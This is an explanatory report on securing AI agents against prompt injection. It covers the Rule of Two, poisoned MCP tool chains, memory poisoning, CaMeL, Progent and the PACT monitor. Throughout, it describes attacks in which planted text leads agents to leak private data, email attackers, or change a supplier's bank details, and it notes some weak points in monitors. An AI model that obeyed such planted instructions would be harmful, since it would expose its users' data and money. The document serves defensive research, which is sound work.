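Servers like GitHub's appear to be rare. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers. They ran the suspicious ones and confirmed that 1,062 could bring in outside text, read private data or send text out. Only two tools could do all three, and two servers combined tools for all three. The researchers couldn't register for many servers that required accounts, so the true numbers may be higher. Still, a designer who checked each server separately for all three abilities would reject almost none.

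Zhao and colleagues then assembled ten chains of three tools each, nine by randomly combining tools from different servers. They planted instructions in a page or message that the first tool would read and ran each chain ten times in Cursor, a coding program, with approvals switched off. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and the attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 runs. The chain that never leaked joined a web scraper to a work-planning board and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers suspect that the model didn't link these tools because they have no natural connection.

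How often data leaked depended heavily on the model. Zhao and colleagues tried three styles of instruction in five programs, using one chain that fetched a page, read a file and sent an email. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 attempts each, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in more than 70 per cent of theirs. Three prepared texts are a mild test, though, because a real attacker can keep rewording.

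A tool's author can also be the attacker. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) describes a weather server that has no access to a user's banking server but can get the assistant to query it, and points out that every tool a user adds can reach the data behind all the others in this way. MCP relies on users to avoid bad combinations of tools, which Willison does not think is reasonable.

Dividing the tools among several agents doesn't solve this if the agents talk to each other. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a team of five agents built to pay suppliers' invoices. Only the email agent reads outside mail, and it can do nothing else. The other four work with company records or bank functions. Each agent satisfies the Rule of Two on its own.

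Alhindi's test for the whole team traces which agents untrusted text and private data can reach, either directly or through other agents. The team breaks the rule if any agent reachable by both can change state or send something out. Four of the five agents met this condition, because the email agent passes what it reads to the invoice agent, whose notes reach the rest.

To test the danger, Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice from a supplier's usual address, as if someone had taken over the supplier's mailbox, with a note instructing any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 23 of 40 runs the note reached the coordinator, which never reads email itself, and in 7 the coordinator changed the account. No payment went to the wrong account, because the team had already approved the invoices with the old details, but the next payment would have gone to the attacker. When an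 ordinary parser that extracts only a few invoice fields replaced the email agent, the note reached no agent in 40 runs.

The team ran on gpt-4o-mini, an old, small model, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. But the path from the inbox to the bank would exist with any model. Ana would have the same problem if a helper without mailbox access read the price pages and sent a free-text summary to an assistant that had the offer.

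### Memory and the next session

Meta's limit applies within a session because a fresh context should contain nothing from earlier tasks. But many agents now have a memory that carries information from one session to the next. Suppose Ana's assistant reads the offer on Monday and saves a note that she has a quote for £48,200. On Thursday she asks it to browse some suppliers' sites, without access to her mailbox. The session appears to have no private data, but the figure is in the context from the start.

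Willison (2026) pointed out that ordinary Claude chat had this weakness in July 2026. Users didn't have to connect a mailbox or any files, because Claude's memories of past conversations already contained private data. Ayush Paul's letter-by-letter attack took data from those memories. Anthropic has since stopped the fetch tool from following links in pages it has fetched, which removes one way to send data out but leaves the memories in place.

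Companies that store memories usually keep each user's memories separate. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) explains that this is not enough, because agents routinely put remembered facts into the arguments of their tool calls. A malicious tool can therefore collect those facts without opening another user's store.

Untrusted content can also reach an agent through its memory. A supplier's page might cause the assistant to save a note that every price check should include a visit to a certain address. The next session would then begin with that untrusted instruction, even if it fetched nothing. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos compares a poisoned memory to a backdoor that loads in every session, and advises companies to log each write to memory as a security event (McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*). Coding agents are exposed because they keep such notes in plain text files,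 which *Bad Memory* (2026) describes as a way for a one-time injection to become a lasting compromise. Researchers have already demonstrated data theft through memory in ChatGPT and Gemini. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) concludes from these cases that such attacks are feasible wherever an agent has both persistent memory and access to external data.

To apply the Rule of Two across sessions, a designer has to treat anything the agent reads from memory as an input that keeps its original properties. Meta does not specify whether writing to memory counts as changing state, but the supplier's trick is a good reason to count it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* suggests letting an agent save private data only to a memory at least as restricted as the data's source. Monday's note would then stay out of Thursday's browsing session, but memory would be less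 useful to Ana because she would have to repeat herself more often.

### Objections

Meta's original diagram labelled the combinations of two properties "safe". In an update to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that untrusted input and the power to change state can together cause harm even without private data. Meta's researchers agreed that the label was wrong and changed it to "lower risk". They described the rule as a minimum for preventing the worst results of prompt injection, not as sufficient security.

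They also replied to the substance of the objection by saying that property B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds secrets. An agent that can pay from Ana's company account therefore has property B even if it can read nothing private. An agent without B can act only on things that don't matter to its user's security, such as a closed test environment. This answers Willison's case, but it makes the rule depend on a correct list of sensitive systems. It also does little to protect outsiders, who might receive spam from an agent with no access to its user's sensitive data or systems.

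In *AI Systems Have Porous Boundaries*, security specialist Jason Rebholz (2025) doubts that "trustworthy senders" are a safe category, because attackers regularly take over real email accounts and write to the owner's contacts. Alhindi's false bank details came from such an address, and Alibaba's instructions to agents came from the company's real servers. Meta's rule doesn't address this problem well. It recommends several layers of defence, but checking the sender can't catch a malicious message sent from the sender's real account. Removing untrusted content is therefore the least dependable of the three repairs for any agent that reads mail.

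The most common complaint is that useful agents need all three properties. McKerchar calls this "the architectural cost of usefulness" and has seen trial projects fail because their agents could do too little. In *Escaping the Trifecta*, Duffield (2026) gives the example of an agent that fixes reported bugs, which needs production data to see what went wrong and web search when the fault involves someone else's system. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the popular personal assistant OpenClaw has all three properties. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses fit the rule badly, especially background work where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

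The complaint is right that a whole task can need all three properties, but the task may never need them at the same time or in the same context. With the one-way switch, Ana gets her full comparison and loses only the automatic email to Ben. Duffield's agent is harder to accommodate, because what it finds in the production data determines what it has to search for. Someone has to supervise such an agent or split it into parts that can't pass free text to each other.

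Meta proposed the rule only for as long as nobody can reliably stop prompt injection, so better models could make it unnecessary. After a July 2026 test in which no injection succeeded against recent Claude models, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic joked that the company should have titled its report "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would like to believe that the problem is solved but wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack that he thinks screening could miss, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running the tests. The command looks like routine setup, but the helper program sends out all the data it can find.

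## How can reading private data be separated from contacting the outside?

Ana's task doesn't require any single model to have her private offer, a stranger's text and a way to contact outsiders at once. A designer can separate them by narrowing the agent's permissions or splitting the agent into parts that each do less. Narrower permissions take less work and suit almost any agent, but they can't solve the whole problem here because Ana wants the assistant to read the offer and then send an email.

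### Narrower permissions

Designers can start by limiting the credentials each tool uses. A mail service may offer a token that can read messages but can't send or delete them. If the token also expires after an hour, anyone who finds it in a log after that can't use it. Giving the assistant its own mailbox narrows access further. If Ana forwards the offer there, a hostile page can expose that message but not the rest of her mail. In the attack that Invariant Labs staged on GitHub, a token limited to the public project would have kept the agent from reading the private ones.

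Permissions can also expire when a task ends. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes controls that let users give an agent a tool for one task or one-time access to sensitive information. The Forum considers it promising to grant each permission only when a task needs it and revoke it immediately afterwards, but lists this as an open research question. Recurring work is the difficulty, because an agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every morning would have to ask for permission each time, which defeats much of its purpose.

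Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, where the agent browses without the user's credentials. Ana loses nothing in this mode, because the suppliers' price pages are public. An attacker who controls a web page then can't use the assistant to get into her bank account or her company's internal sites, but can still try to extract the offer from the model's context.

When the agent does have to log in, a broker can hold the credentials. The broker is an ordinary program that adds the password or token to a request after the model has written it, so the model never receives the secret and can't leak it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a roughly similar design for Chrome's agent. The browser asks the user before it signs in to a site with a saved password, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords.

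A broker is little use if the agent can read the password somewhere else. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in AI features and found that some let the agent read text in masked password fields. A broker also doesn't protect the data that the password unlocks. Once the broker has signed the assistant in to Ana's mailbox, the assistant, if compromised, can read her mail as easily as if it knew the password.

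### Showing a tool only when a step needs it

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes choosing again at every step which tools the agent can see. Each tool has a risk level and a list of the facts it needs and produces. A risky tool also has a set of required authorisations. The agent sees it only when all of these are among the facts established so far and the tool is the next step on the best path to the goal. For example, the tool for sending email stays hidden until the recipient has been confirmed.

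The test used 182 tasks and 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looked useful before the agent was authorised to use it. Three differently worded injections targeted each of these 80 tasks, making 240 attempts per method. The agent was a simple program that followed every injection if the tool the attacker wanted was visible to it.

| Tools the agent can see | Average number of risky tools visible per step | Attack success rate |
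|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that could run at this point | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next on the shortest path to the goal | 0.20 | 25% |
| The next on the best path, if authorised | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five methods. Seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro, gave the same results under the last two methods, 25 and 0 per cent respectively.

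These figures confirm the method's logic more than they measure its practical value. The zero follows from the design, because an agent can't call a tool that the surrounding program refuses to run. The 25 per cent comes from the test, since Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote 20 of the 80 tasks to contain a dangerous shortcut. Their more informative result is that the attack success rate went back up to 25 per cent when they let the injected text forge the authorisation. The method therefore works only if the confirmation of a recipient comes from the user or a trusted check, never from the content of an email.

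For Ana, this would hide the email tool until the comparison was ready and she had confirmed Ben as the recipient. Iyer and Suresh Babu state that their method doesn't catch bad arguments to an authorised tool, so once the email tool was available, the assistant could still write to someone else. A web fetch also fits both the lowest and highest risk classes, because their rules put tools that only read in the lowest and tools whose effects outsiders can observe in the highest.

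Tools increasingly come packaged with instructions, as "skills" that users download to teach an agent a procedure. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 68,312 skills and found that 6,590, nearly 10 per cent, did more than the user's request called for. One skill, meant to chart the user's hours of focused work, also included instructions to send the report, network settings and the user's command history to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram.

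The same action can be right for one request and excessive for another. Wu and colleagues therefore generate plausible requests for each skill, remove the suspect action and check whether the task still succeeds. They then rewrite the skill so that the action runs only when the request calls for it. This reduced excessive actions by 88.56 per cent without breaking any of the tasks they tested. About 11 per cent of excessive actions remained, so such rewriting can't be the only safeguard.

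### A planner and a reader

Splitting the agent addresses the risk that remains after its permissions are narrowed. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting it into two models. The privileged model, or planner, takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model, or reader, handles untrusted text and has no tools. Willison assumed that the reader could "go rogue at any moment".

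An ordinary program, the controller, passes requests and results between the planner and the reader. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under the name `$VAR1`. The planner then asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the reader, stores the result as `$VAR2` and tells the planner only that the summary is ready. The planner then asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user. The planner directs the task without seeing any of the email's text, so an instruction in the email can't change what the planner does.

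Willison allowed the controller to pass the reader's answer to the planner only after checking that it is one of a few fixed categories, because a word such as "invoice" can't carry an attack. The planner must refer to any other text by a variable name, without seeing it. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and a single programming mistake can let untrusted text reach the planner.

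It also has a flaw that he missed. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, so the planner has the reader extract it. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the reader can return the attacker's address. The planner's steps are still the ones the user intended, but the document goes to the attacker.

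The text of a message can leak data in the same way. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an assistant that answers an email using the user's private notes. The reader receives both the email and the notes, and hidden instructions in the email make it quote the notes in its draft. The planner then sends the draft to the attacker, as already planned. Keeping tools away from the reader doesn't prevent this, because the planner sends whatever the reader writes.

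### CaMeL and Ana's task

Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL to fix this. Its planner writes the whole plan as a short computer program before anyone has opened a message or a page. As Willison explained in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the program is in a restricted form of Python, because models write that language well. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs it line by line. For Ana's request, a simplified version might look like this:

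```
mail   = search_mailbox("confidential offer")
offer  = ask_reader("total price in this message", mail, type=number)
prices = []
for address in price_pages:
    page = fetch(address)
    prices.append(ask_reader("price on this page", page, type=number))
send_email(to=contact("Ben"), body=table(offer, prices))
```

The planner receives only Ana's request and a description of the available tools. It copies the three web addresses from her request into `price_pages` and plans to take Ben's address from her contact list. At this stage `offer` is only a name, and the planner never receives its value, £48,200.

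The interpreter now runs the program. It searches the mailbox and passes the message to the reader, which has to return a number. It then fetches each price page and passes it to the reader in a separate call. The hidden notice on the third supplier's page may well mislead the reader. But the reader has no tool for opening another address, the call for that page doesn't include Ana's offer, and the reader can only return a number.

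CaMeL also tags every value with permissions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes two kinds of tag, one for where a value came from and one for who may read it. Suppose Ana has marked the offer as readable only by herself and Ben. The table depends on the offer, so that restriction also applies to the table. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter calls a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny". Ben is a permitted reader, so the policy allows the email.

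The same check fixes Willison's design. In the example with Bob, the address comes from the reader, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted and can ask the user before sending anything there. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) analyses a similar program mathematically. In that program, an injection in the email can't alter the subject or body of the outgoing message because the planner wrote both. The extracted address stays marked as untrusted wherever the program uses it.

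Ana's attacker needed several things to happen, and CaMeL prevents most of them:

| What the attacker wants | What happens in CaMeL |
|---|---|
| The hidden notice changes the assistant's next action | The planner has already written the program and never reads the page |
| The assistant searches the mailbox for more secrets | The program contains one search, and the reader can't add another |
| The assistant requests an address containing `offer=48200` | The program fetches only the three addresses Ana supplied |
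| The email goes to a stranger | The address comes from Ana's contacts, and the policy checks who may read the offer |
| The email to Ben contains an image that leaks the figure | The reader can supply only numbers, and ordinary code builds the table |
| The comparison contains a false price | Nothing prevents this |

The protection for images depends on how the planner wrote the program. If Ana asked for a written commentary instead of a table, one call to the reader might include both the offer and the hostile page. The reader could then put the figure from the offer into an image address in the commentary. The policy would allow the email because Ben may read everything in it. The email would therefore still have to be plain text.

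CaMeL can also keep more private data from the companies that run the models. Extracting a price is easier than writing a program, so a small model on Ana's own computer could read her mail. The company that runs the larger planning model would then see her request but none of her mail.

But somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues list this among the system's main limitations. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, doubts that ordinary users should have to think about such rules.

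### Simpler designs

Many agents do only one kind of job and don't need a programming language of their own. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs. Two are Willison's pair of models and the approach behind CaMeL, and the other four are simpler to build. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

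With an **action selector**, the model translates the user's request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service agent might fetch a link to the last order or direct the user to the password settings. Text in the results can't influence the agent, so it can't start a leak. But the developer has to foresee every action, and the agent can't do any task that requires reading the results. For example, it could send Ben a ready-made report but couldn't compare prices for Ana.

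In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data, and the surrounding program blocks any other call. If a user asks for today's schedule to go to a manager, the plan has one calendar call and one email to a fixed address. A hostile calendar entry can change the email's text but can't add a recipient. This protection is weaker if the plan fixes the tools but not their arguments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant whose plan is to find and move files. An injection could make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

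They think an email assistant would lose little usefulness under this design, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on untrusted text. But in one of their sample requests, a user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The order of steps is fixed (read the email, search the inbox, reply), yet the sender's text determines what the assistant searches for. An attacker could ask for a harmless fact in visible text and for something confidential in hidden text. The assistant might then encode the confidential part in invisible characters, which even a careful user could miss when checking the draft.

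In the **map-reduce** pattern, a separate model reads each untrusted document and returns an answer in a strictly limited form, and another step combines the answers. In the paper's example, an agent looks for this month's invoices, and one model per file answers only yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. A hostile file can get itself included, but it can't make the agent collect other files and email them to a stranger. The loop over price pages in Ana's program works the same way, so the third supplier can falsify its own price but not the other two suppliers' prices.

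With **context minimisation**, the program deletes text from the model's context once it is no longer needed. This protects against hostile text in the user's own message, such as a prompt pasted from an attacker's website. A shop's chatbot could turn the message into a database query, delete the message, and then write an answer from the results. If the pasted text included instructions to hide the customer's data in a link, they would be gone before the model wrote the answer.

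### Chrome's two sets of websites

Google has applied the idea of separation to its Chrome browser, which gained an agent called auto browse on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). Browsers' same-origin policy has long stopped one website from reading another's content. An agent that can read and click on every site the user has logged in to can bypass this policy if a hostile page gets it to copy data from one site to another.

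In December 2025, Parker described Google's approach, in which Chrome keeps a read-only set and a read-writable set of websites for each task. The agent may read sites in both sets but may click and type only on those in the read-writable set. If a page includes a frame from a site outside both sets, such as an advertisement, the browser doesn't show that frame to the model. A separate component decides which sites are relevant to the task. It receives no web content, so a hostile site can't use its content to get itself added to either set.

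For Ana, the suppliers' sites would be read-only and her webmail read-writable. If the agent followed the hidden notice and tried to type the £48,200 into a supplier's contact form, Chrome would block it. Opening a page also sends data, so Chrome accepts an address written by the model only if it is known and public. That should rule out any address ending in `offer=48200`. An agent could still reveal something through its choice of which public page to open.

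Limiting which sites the agent can use doesn't control who receives the email. The agent has to be able to type in Ana's webmail, and the webmail site accepts any recipient, so the sets of sites can't prevent it from writing to a stranger instead of Ben. Google relies on a second model to check each proposed action against the user's goal without seeing the web pages, and on asking the user before the agent sends a message. The sets also depend partly on a model's judgement, because a variant of that second model decides whether a new site is relevant.

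According to Parker, Google's first version implemented only half of the design, tracking just the read-writable set. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests of Chrome in late January and early February 2026 suggest that the missing half matters. In their attack, a hostile page includes a frame from a sensitive site, such as a bank. When the user asks for a summary, hidden text on the page instructs the agent to include the frame's content and type the whole summary into a form that sends it to the attacker.

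They carried out the full attack only on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. In Chrome they found the conditions necessary for the attack, so an injection that got past the model's resistance could have stolen data from another site. In *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026), Berschadski wrote that Google was limiting the agent to sites strictly relevant to the task, but he did not mention a separate read-only set.

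### When the next step depends on the text

All the designs that fix a plan in advance have trouble when the agent learns halfway through what it needs to do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) found that most of the legitimate tasks that failed under CaMeL failed for this reason. An ordinary agent can add a step after reading a result, but CaMeL can follow only the paths in its program. Its planner also has to write code for results it has never seen, so the researchers first had to document the exact format of every tool's output.

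A planner can write its program to handle some surprises, such as a supplier listing bulk prices on a separate page. The program can have the reader extract the link, then fetch that page. The supplier chooses the address, but the reader extracts the link without seeing the offer, so the address can't contain the offer. If the program doesn't handle this case, Ana gets the wrong price or an error. Letting the planner read the page and try again would solve that, but would also expose the planner to the hidden notice.

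Duffield's bug-fixing agent is a harder case, because no planner could write its search terms in advance. The component that reads the private data could write them, but they would then derive from that data, and a policy that protected the data would block the search.

A prepared branch can also leak private information. Suppose Ana's program opens a supplier's order page only if the supplier's price is below her existing offer. The supplier sees the visit and learns that her offer is higher than its price, although the request contains no private text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that tags that follow only the data can't stop such leaks. CaMeL's strict mode also tags whatever depends on a branch, but Peters-Gill and colleagues note that its interpreter can miss some of these dependencies.

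### False data and text that travels on

An attacker who can't change the plan may still change the data it uses. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists malicious data as a separate threat from malicious instructions. For example, the third supplier could show human visitors £51,000 and put £46,000 in the hidden text. The reader would return £46,000, and the interpreter would follow the plan correctly but send Ben a wrong comparison.

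Mistakes can cause the same problem. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a helper agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates requested and returned data for similar ones instead. The main program, which had been written beforehand, continued as normal. A program can include checks, for example that a price falls within a plausible range, but only for errors the planner expects.

Written summaries are risky because they can carry instructions to the next reader. Willison warned in 2023 that a hostile prompt can make a model repeat the prompt in its output, so developers should also treat everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted. A commentary on supplier prices might do no harm in Ana's system, then reach Ben as a message from a trusted colleague. Ben's assistant reads his mail and has its own tools. The instructions can also target a person. Willison imagined a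 summary containing instructions for the user to paste a block of scrambled text into a website in return for a funny picture, where the block contained the user's private data.

### Handing work to sub-agents

Dividing a task among sub-agents adds no protection if each one inherits all its parent's tools and credentials. A sub-agent that reads price pages but also has Ana's mailbox token poses the same risk as the original assistant. Each sub-agent should get only the tools and credentials its part of the task requires, and never more than its parent has.

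Narrow tools aren't enough either, even if every agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2. One could query a database, another could send emails and Slack messages, and an orchestrator directed both. The researchers asked the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

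The database agent and the orchestrator ran the same programs with and without the attack. The orchestrator then put the summary into a sentence asking the messaging agent to send it to Julie. The messaging agent treated everything its parent sent as its user's request, so its planner read the attacker's text as a trusted instruction. The planner wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the data to the attacker.

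The researchers call this boundary laundering and prove that it extends beyond their example to any team of two or more agents that meets three conditions: parent agents call child agents, at least one tool returns untrusted text, and agents can pass the result of one call into the next. In any such team, some user request will let the untrusted text determine an agent's plan.

Their remedy is to give agents two channels. One carries the parent's instruction, which the child's planner reads. The other carries data, which the child's program can use but its planner never sees. The interpreter refuses any call whose instruction depends on a tool's output. The orchestrator can therefore ask the messaging agent to send "the provided content" to a recipient, but can't paste the content into the instruction.

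The tests ran five models on a version of AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks, with 949 attacked tasks per model for each design. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent separately, and in none with the two channels. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents relied on laundering. On another set of tasks, about industrial equipment, adding the second channel reduced the share of completed tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

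The 12.9 per cent comes almost entirely from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, 1.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, so this test gives little evidence of how much CaMeL helps newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero doesn't show it is immune, because attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model tested in larger competitions. The team of agents in the Slack experiment would still have leaked less with tighter delegation. Its messaging agent could send email, which the task didn't require. If the orchestrator had passed on only the right to message Julie, the messaging agent would have received the attacker's instruction but been unable to carry it out.

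## What can be checked in the arguments of a tool call?

Ana's assistant needs permission to send email so it can send her summary to Ben, but the same permission would also let it send the £48,200 figure to a stranger. A tool call lists the recipient in a separate field, so ordinary code can check it and block the call before the message is sent.

### Where the monitor sits

The policy monitor belongs between the model and the tools. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes two ways to put one there. A developer can build the monitor into the agent's program as a library, or a user can redirect the agent's tool connections to a proxy, a separate program that checks each call and passes on only those it allows. The proxy requires no changes to the agent.

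A company can also put one gateway in front of systems that many agents share. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) presents a design from the software company Redpanda that checks both calls and their results. The gateway can block a call, narrow a search or limit the number of records. It also removes records and fields that the agent should not have before the result enters the model's context. The gateway gets the calling agent's identity from the platform, not from the call's arguments, because a compromised agent could put another agent's name in the arguments.

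Some agents send web requests directly to a service. Imbue's *Fine-grained HTTP permissions for AI agents* shows that rules can cover these requests too. In its example, an agent may create notes in a note-taking program but may not read existing ones, although both actions use requests to the same server.

### Three rules for Ana's assistant

For Ana's task, the rules on outbound calls could be this short:

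```
block every call that no rule allows

allow send_email
    if every address in to, cc and bcc is Ben's
    and the body is plain text

allow fetch_page
    if url is exactly one of the three addresses Ana typed

forbid send_email
    if it has any attachment
```

The recipient rule covers all three address fields because the assistant could otherwise write to Ben and send a hidden copy to a stranger. The web rule compares the whole address because a rule that compared only the server's name would accept the third supplier's address with `offer=48200` added to the end. Ana asked for a summary, which needs no attachment, so the last rule keeps the assistant from attaching whole messages or files. The monitor applies "forbid" rules first, so it blocks any email with an attachment, even one to Ben. The task also needs a rule that lets the assistant search the mailbox for the offer.

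These rules apply to each call separately, so they would let the assistant send Ben a thousand emails. Databricks addresses this in its product Omnigent, where a policy can keep a record of the session. The company gives the example of a sales agent that is allowed to email a customer. If the agent sent thousands of emails, that would point to a bug or an attack.

### Rules that change during a task

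Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, uses rules of this kind. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, a numerical limit or a text pattern. The rule also specifies whether Progent responds to a refusal by ending the run, asking the user or returning an error message. By default, Progent sends the agent a message that gives the reason for the refusal and repeats the user's request, so that the agent can try another way.

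Nobody can write such rules by hand for every request. In Progent, a language model drafts them from the user's request and the list of tools before the agent has read anything untrusted. But sometimes the agent can't tell what a task requires until it has started. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The to-do list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now legitimately needs more tools, but an attacker could send an email that requests more tools in the same way.

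Progent therefore checks whether each proposed change to the rules would widen the agent's access. If the new rules allow only tool calls that the current rules already allow, Progent applies them automatically. If they allow even one new call, Progent treats the change as an expansion and requires approval, however many other permissions the change removes.

Progent turns both sets of rules into logical formulas, because there are too many possible messages to compare the sets call by call. It gives the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a list of conditions. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P blocks. If no such call exists, the change is safe to apply.

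In the example, adding the Slack tool expands the agent's permissions. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, limiting messages to that name narrows them. If a hostile email then leads the model to propose a rule that allows sending email to an outsider, the solver detects another expansion. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, even if an attacker has completely misled the model that drafts the rules.

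The approvals are the weak point. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead Progent to relax its rules, and a careless approval would let that happen. Even the legitimate approval in the Slack example is broad, since it lets the agent write to anyone on Slack until the permission is narrowed later.

When Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of rule changes needed approval, so a person might have time to read those that did. For their main results, however, they approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. Those results show how well a model can draft rules, but they give little evidence of how much protection the solver adds.

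### Where a value came from

Ana can name Ben in advance, but users don't always know the recipient. In an example from Google DeepMind's work on CaMeL, Bob's address was in the meeting notes, where an attacker could have changed it. A monitor can't compare such an address with a fixed list, but it can check the address's provenance, the record of which sources it came from.

In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe PACT, a monitor they built that checks each argument of a tool call separately. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The body of the email has to draw on the page, but the recipient must not come from it.

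PACT has a contract for each tool, which gives every argument one of six roles. The role determines how far the monitor has to trust the argument's source:

| Role | What the argument does | Minimum trust by default | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Decides where something goes | User | Recipient, web address, file path |
| Command | Decides what a system executes | User or trusted, depending on the tool | Shell command |
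| Credential | Gives access | Trusted | Password, access token |
| Content | Carries text | External | Body of an email |
| Selector | Picks out an object | Depends on the tool | Number of the message to open |
| Control | Changes how the tool behaves | Set cautiously | Permission to overwrite a file |

Each value has one of four levels of trust. Fixed values from the agent's own software rank highest, followed by what the user typed, then results from internal tools. Web pages, emails, retrieved files and data from outside services rank lowest, as "external". Each value also has a list of its origins and of any conditions it has yet to meet.

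When the agent combines two values, the result keeps all the origins and outstanding conditions of both and takes the lower of their two trust levels. A web address that joins a server name Ana typed to a path from a supplier's page therefore counts as external. Rewriting or summarising a value can't raise its trust level.

Before each call, PACT runs three tests on every argument. The argument's trust must reach the minimum for its role, none of its origins may be on its list of forbidden sources, and it must have met all its conditions. If any test fails, PACT blocks the call. A designer can allow exceptions by having a trusted procedure issue a certificate for one failed test. The certificate applies only to specified roles, so approval to quote an address in a report would not allow its use as a recipient.

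PACT would stop the leak through the supplier's hidden notice. It requires a target to have at least user trust, and the address of the second page comes from the notice. It would accept the price comparison as the body of the email. But if the assistant had looked up Ben's address in Ana's contacts, PACT would by default block the email to him, because the result of a lookup ranks below what she typed. To allow that email, the designer would have to declare the contact list a trusted source or provide a certificate.

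PACT's trust levels track who could have influenced a value, not who may read it. Suppose Ana types both the £48,200 figure and the supplier's address into her request. A hostile page could then get the assistant to add the figure to the address. Because both parts have user trust, the combined address could pass, and the supplier would find the figure in its log. Preventing this requires a separate confidentiality label.

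### The separation theorem

Fan and colleagues prove that a monitor that makes one decision for a whole call can't handle the email example. Their flat monitor labels each tool high or low. It blocks a call to a high-label tool if any argument's trust is below a fixed threshold, and allows all other calls. They show that in some situations every flat monitor makes a mistake, while a monitor with roles makes none.

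The proof needs only two calls to the same email tool:

| Call | Source of the recipient | Source of the body |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | User | Web page |
| Attack | Web page | Web page |

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a summary of a web page, and the page tries to change the recipient. The legitimate call and the attack both contain text from the page, so a flat monitor, which judges a call by its least trusted argument, has to treat them alike. It must either stop the user from emailing the summary or let the page choose who receives it. A monitor with roles applies a separate rule to each argument. It requires user-level trust for the recipient and accepts external text in the body, so it allows the legitimate call and blocks the attack.

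The theorem is correct but covers only a crude kind of monitor. A Progent rule that names the permitted recipient would also distinguish the two calls, and a CaMeL policy, which receives each argument with its own tags, could too. Fan and colleagues nonetheless treat CaMeL as a whole-call defence, along with FIDES, another system that labels data. Their first experiment compared PACT with simplified versions of both that they wrote themselves.

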